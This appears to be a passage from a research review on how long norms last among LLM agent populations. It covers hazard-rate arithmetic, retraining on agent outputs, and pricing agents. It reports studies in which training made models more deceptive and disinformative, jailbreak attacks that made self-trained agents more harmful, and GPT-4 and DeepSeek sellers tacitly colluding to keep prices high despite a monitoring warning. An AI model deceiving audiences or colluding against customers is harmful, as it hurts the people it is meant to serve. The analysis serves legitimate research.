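A model may recognise a familiar game even when the prompt leaves out the payoffs. In a simulation by Takata and colleagues, GPT-4o agents developed shared hashtags around a crowded bar, and some left voluntarily for the good of the group, although nobody had set them a goal. But the prompt named the El Farol Bar, a well-known problem in which going out is enjoyable only if most others stay at home. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change the behaviour, but Anagnou and Salge note that the model could still have recognised the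 structure of the problem.

Changing one social detail at a time is more promising. Bito and colleagues had models vote in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer, after hearing peers argue for the other option. Models conformed more when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the peers were colleagues they would keep working with. Five of the six models showed this kind of conformity. The models had no points to maximise, and a general tendency to recognise the experiment can't easily explain a difference between two versions of the same scene.

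The auditors also suggest using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, because their training data should contain nothing about experiments devised later. This would help researchers rule out recall, but it would reveal little about the agents companies now deploy.

Anagnou and Salge propose studying those agents using the logs of real systems. Researchers could reconstruct a system at a particular moment, replay it, and cut the channels through which agents reward or punish one another. If a regularity disappeared in the replay, this would be evidence that the agents had been maintaining it during their ordinary work.

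## What short runs can say about how long norms last

A convention that lasts 30 population rounds in a naming game lasts a month if the agents complete one round a day, but 43 minutes if they complete 1,000. The experiment can't show which figure applies, because its program starts each interaction as soon as the previous one ends. To say how long a norm will last in calendar time, we also need to know how often the agents that follow it interact.

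### Clocks that do not convert into years

The donor game's unit, the generation, is even harder to convert into calendar time. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the boundary between generations could represent users replacing agents that do worse than their peers, or a provider changing the prompt or the underlying model. A user can switch agents in an afternoon, whereas new models arrive months apart. They call the boundary idealised because these changes don't happen to everyone at once.

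The towns in Emergence World ran for 15 days of real time, but how much the agents did in that time depended on the system's design. Kade, the agent that retaliated against an arsonist, took 4,122 actions, or about one every five minutes. A system that called its models more often would fit the same history into a shorter time.

Response times on real networks vary widely. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), Brach, Beltoft and colleagues analyse 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. Half of the posts that received a comment got their first within about 34 seconds, but the average was 1.4 hours because some first comments took far longer.

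### From rounds to calendar days

The chance that a norm still in force fails in the next unit of time is its hazard. As long as the hazards are small, those from different causes simply add up:

hazard per day = (rounds per day × hazard per round) + (generations per day × hazard per generation) + daily hazard from outside events.

The hazard per generation covers only the extra risk from replacing agents, not the risk from outside events such as a change in the law, a new product or a deliberate attack.

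Suppose a norm has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in each round and a 1 in 100 chance in each generation, and that outside events would end it after ten years on average. The table compares a slow population with one that runs 1,000 times faster.

| | Slow population | Fast population |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per day | 10 | 10,000 |
| Generations | One every 1,000 days | One a day |
| Average lifetime of the norm | 7 years | 9 days |
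| Share of failures due to outside events | 71% | 0.2% |

The norm fails about 290 times sooner in the fast population, rather than 1,000 times sooner, because outside events occur at the same calendar rate in both populations. The main threat also changes, so someone who had watched the slow population would have learned mostly about outside events, which hardly matter in the fast one.

The naming game's stability tests provide evidence about one part of this sum, the hazard per round, as do the conformity experiments in which a group kept an opinion after the stubborn agents had left. The donor game and the transmission chains provide evidence about another part, the hazard per generation. In the two-state copying example, the 2% chance of losing a trait at each pass is a hazard per generation.

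Experiments with committed minorities only partly help to estimate the hazard from outside events. The hazard from attacks is the number of attacks per day multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. These experiments estimate that chance for a minority of a given size, but not how often attacks will happen. An attacker that is itself a fast program could also try more often, in which case the hazard from attacks would grow with speed too.

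The agents in Emergence World responded to live news and weather as well as to one another, so a failure on the tenth day could have come from outside events or from the other agents. The towns also provide little evidence about whether norms last across generations, because none of them gained a new agent, although Akkil and colleagues report that the mixed town approved one, called Lux, that never appeared.

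### What 1,200 rounds without a failure rule out

Suppose researchers run 40 independent populations for 30 rounds each and no convention fails. That makes 1,200 rounds of observation. If the hazard per round is a constant *h*, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − *h*)^1,200 ≈ e^(−1,200*h*).

If a convention has a constant probability *h* of failing in each round, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,200 rounds falls to 5% when *h* is about 3/1,200, or 0.0025. This is the 95% upper bound on *h*, because any larger value would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. At that bound, half of all conventions would fail within ln 2/0.0025 ≈ 277 rounds, which a population running 1,000 rounds a day would complete in under seven hours.

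From these 1,200 rounds, we can't tell whether a convention would last an afternoon or centuries. We would see the same rounds if the hazard of failure were zero, so the seven-hour figure is not a forecast that conventions will fail by then.

The naming-game evidence is a little weaker than this example because the stability tests had so few runs. In a separate analysis, Ashery and colleagues followed populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents that started in agreement on M, with ten runs of 100 population rounds for each model. The populations stayed at or close to agreement. With no failures in 1,000 rounds, the upper bound on each model's failure rate is 0.003 per round, so the norm's median lifetime could be as short as 231 rounds, or five and a half hours at the faster pace.

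Longer experiments would help, but they would have to be very long. Showing with 95% confidence that the median lifetime is at least a year takes about 4.3 years' worth of rounds without a failure. At 1,000 rounds a day, that is 1.6 million rounds, or 76 million choices for a population of 24. Drawing choices from a table of measured probabilities, as Flint and colleagues did, would make this practical, but only for agents whose model never changes.

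A median lifetime of one year is also a low standard for a norm that protects people, since half of such norms would fail within the year. To show a 99% chance of lasting ten years, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 years' worth of rounds without a failure. They can't realistically observe that many, so any confidence that such a norm will last would have to come from understanding what keeps it in place.

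The bound also applies only to the model, prompt and group size tested, and a metastable convention may last far longer in a larger group.

### When the hazard changes

All of this assumes that a norm has the same chance of failing in its first round as in its thousandth. If so, 40 runs of 30 rounds are as informative as one run of 1,200. If that chance changes as the norm ages, the short runs are less informative, because they provide no data beyond round 30.

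Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the norm's age, so that it equals *at* at round *t*. Over 30 rounds, one run accumulates a total hazard of *a* × 30²/2 = 450*a*, and 40 runs accumulate 18,000*a*. Since no norm failed, the upper bound on *a* is 3/18,000. At that value, half of the norms fail within 91 rounds, compared with 277 at the upper bound for a constant hazard. If the hazard stayed at zero until round 30 and then jumped, the experiment would set no limit on the hazard after the jump.

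Norms could plausibly become more likely to break down as a run goes on, because small changes accumulate when agents rewrite what they pass on, and a longer history gives agents more grievances to act on. In the Claude town in Emergence World, the classifier flagged no deception until the tenth day.

The average hazard across populations can also fall over time, because fragile norms tend to fail first. Suppose half of all populations have a fragile norm with a 10% hazard per round, and the other half have a sturdy norm with a hazard of 0.01%. After 30 rounds, only 4% of the fragile norms remain, so nearly all the survivors are sturdy. Most of them would last for thousands more rounds, much longer than someone extrapolating from the early failures would expect.

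A run's stopping point also matters. Gupta and colleagues ended their fishery runs at 50 rounds to limit costs and because most populations in preliminary runs had collapsed by about then. That limit is reasonable for comparing groups that collapse, but a group that reaches it might fail in the next round or never. Even if all ten runs in one condition reached round 50, the median lifetime could still be 116 rounds.

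### What the experiments hold fixed

A longer run of the same program would still leave out many of the changes that deployed agents face.

| Held fixed | In the experiments | Among deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each model stays the same throughout a run | Developers retrain and replace models |
| Payoffs | A match in the naming game always earns 100 points | Prices, tasks and users' wishes change |
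| Membership | The same agents usually stay for a whole run, often all on one model | Agents come and go, and run on different models |
| Memory | Naming-game agents remember five interactions | Agents may keep records for months |
| Reminders | The program repeats the goal and the rules in every prompt | Operators may reword, shorten or drop instructions |

These simplifications can bias estimates of how long norms last in different directions. Constant payoffs probably make norms look more durable than they are, because agents never have a new reason to abandon them. A short memory can make norms look more fragile than they are. An agent with five lines of history can lose all trace of the old convention after five meetings with committed agents, while an agent with months of records would not.

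The reminders in the prompt may matter most. Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes that exist only while the text describing them is in the prompt from "emulated" stakes, which training has left in the weights. If every prompt repeats that a match earns 100 points, 30 successful rounds are more like 30 short tests than one long one. An agent that relies on seeing the rule may drop the behaviour as soon as an operator removes the rule from the prompt. Researchers could check this by stating the rule once, at the start, and recording how long agents follow it.

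### Retraining agents on interactions

Changing the model's weights is the biggest departure from these designs because it also changes how likely an agent is to give each response to the same history. A few recent experiments retrain models on what agents wrote or did, but they measure honesty and safety rather than conventions.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, GPT-4o mini played 20 simulated people who chose between two messages. They then trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

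Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with the simpler method.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 30.0 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
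| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. El and Zou emphasise relative changes in their abstract, pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

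They describe the pattern as a bargain in which models gain success at the cost of honesty, but some of the results don't fit. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose by more than half after training, yet its win rate against the untrained version stayed close to 50%. Llama's social media posts won more often after training and contained less disinformation. Rewarding popularity can evidently make a model less honest, but dishonesty doesn't always help it win.

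These results compare trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself. Brach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 232,000 Moltbook posts and then gave it TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With the most intensive training, its score on questions with one correct answer fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Agents' writing may not be the main cause, because training on the same number of Reddit posts lowered the score to 21.4%, and with the lightest training, the Reddit version scored worse than the Moltbook one.

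In both experiments, the retrained models never rejoined the population that had produced the training data. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fed the results of agents' interactions back into the agents for 20 rounds, using agents based on Qwen3-8B. In one version, a questioner wrote problems for a solver, and the program updated the weights of both from the results. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory, but their weights did not change.

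After each round, Wang and colleagues attacked the models with text designed to defeat their safety training. In the version with weight updates, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Harmfulness rose less in the version with memory, but truthfulness fell faster. The models already gave quite harmful answers under attack at the start, so their weak defences became only moderately worse. The experiment also involved only a questioner and a solver, so it is weak evidence about societies of agents.

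Wang and colleagues go further and argue that safety must decay in any isolated society that keeps learning from itself. Their proof uses a standard result from information theory, that if nothing from outside enters the system, an update can't increase the information its state contains about human values. But that amount could stay the same, so to prove a decline they also assume that behaviour missing from the training data becomes less likely. This may often be true, but it is an empirical claim, and 20 rounds with one small model are weak evidence that decay is inevitable.

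None of these three experiments started with a norm that the agents had formed themselves. A direct test would let a population agree on Q, retrain the model on the records of its games, delete every agent's history and start again. Without retraining, the agents would go back to choosing almost at random, whereas retrained agents might all pick Q from the first interaction. So although retraining could erode a norm, it could also preserve one after the original reason for it had gone. Anagnou and Salge make a similar point about training on human approval, where the reward ends when the developer deploys the model but the behaviour continues.

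### Norms that protect outsiders

When an agent follows a naming convention, both it and its partner benefit. A rule against deceiving customers, however, may cost the agents money, and the people it protects may not belong to the group that would have to enforce it. Even if conventions turned out to last for decades, that would be weak evidence about how long such a rule would last.

The closest experiments concern sellers that keep prices high at their customers' expense. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes the market in detail and repeats the experiment with a cheaper model. With prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, seller 1 sells

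*q*₁ = 100 e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

units. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1 to supply.

If both sellers consider only the current period, they charge the competitive price of 1.47 and earn 22.3 each. If both charge 1.93, the price a monopolist would choose, they earn 33.7 each. But when one charges 1.93, the other can cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 41.2, leaving its rival with 20.0. The sellers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which high prices are the cooperative outcome, though customers then pay 31% more and buy 23% less than at the competitive price.

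The agents could communicate only through their prices, and they were not instructed to collude. Each saw the last 100 periods and its own notes from the previous period. Prices still rose above the competitive level. One version of the prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and profits under it often came close to a monopolist's. Under another version, which included a reminder that a lower price sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

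Fish and colleagues also looked for what kept prices up. Agents tended to lower their price after a rival did, which resembles punishment. In a further test, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more than it had originally, so the fear of retaliation, at least as written in the notes, helped keep the price high. Much the same mechanism supports cooperation in the donor game, so Vallinder and Hughes ask how to get agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people.

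Garra tested three ways of protecting customers, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted damages from profits when prices stayed high, but the agents weren't told about this rule. The last added a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level. The table shows results for the prompt that encouraged high prices, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Each condition had seven runs.

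| Protection | Average price on the scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The zero point for the last row is lower because a third seller reduces the competitive price. With seven runs and one model, the exact ranking is uncertain. The warning is the closest of the three to a rule with no enforcer, and prices in most runs stayed above the competitive level despite it. Damages worked better even though the agents' notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, so this result is evidence about incentives rather than a norm. Garra compared separate runs with and without each protection, so the results don't show whether fair prices would last after the regulator is gone.

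Agreements that harm outsiders can be fragile too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, but differences in patience reduced this margin. Pairing a language-model agent with an older type of learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion. The margin was 36% with three language-model agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. A crowded market with different kinds of agents may therefore protect customers better than any rule the agents hold.

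This fragility is only partly reassuring in a fast population. Sellers that return to competitive prices still have a reason to try high ones again, but sellers that have abandoned a costly rule have no reason of their own to go back to it. Over many rounds, how often each arrangement returns matters as well as how often it fails.

Agents can also harm outsiders without cooperating. El and Zou's sellers competed with one another, and their pitches still became more misleading. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms consumers.

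*Institutional AI* also notes that automated pricing lets competing sellers monitor and retaliate against one another at machine speed. Human enforcement doesn't speed up to match. If a market has 1,000 pricing periods a day and a regulator checks it once a day, a breach goes unnoticed for about 500 periods on average. Garra's damages avoided this delay because the program calculated them every period.
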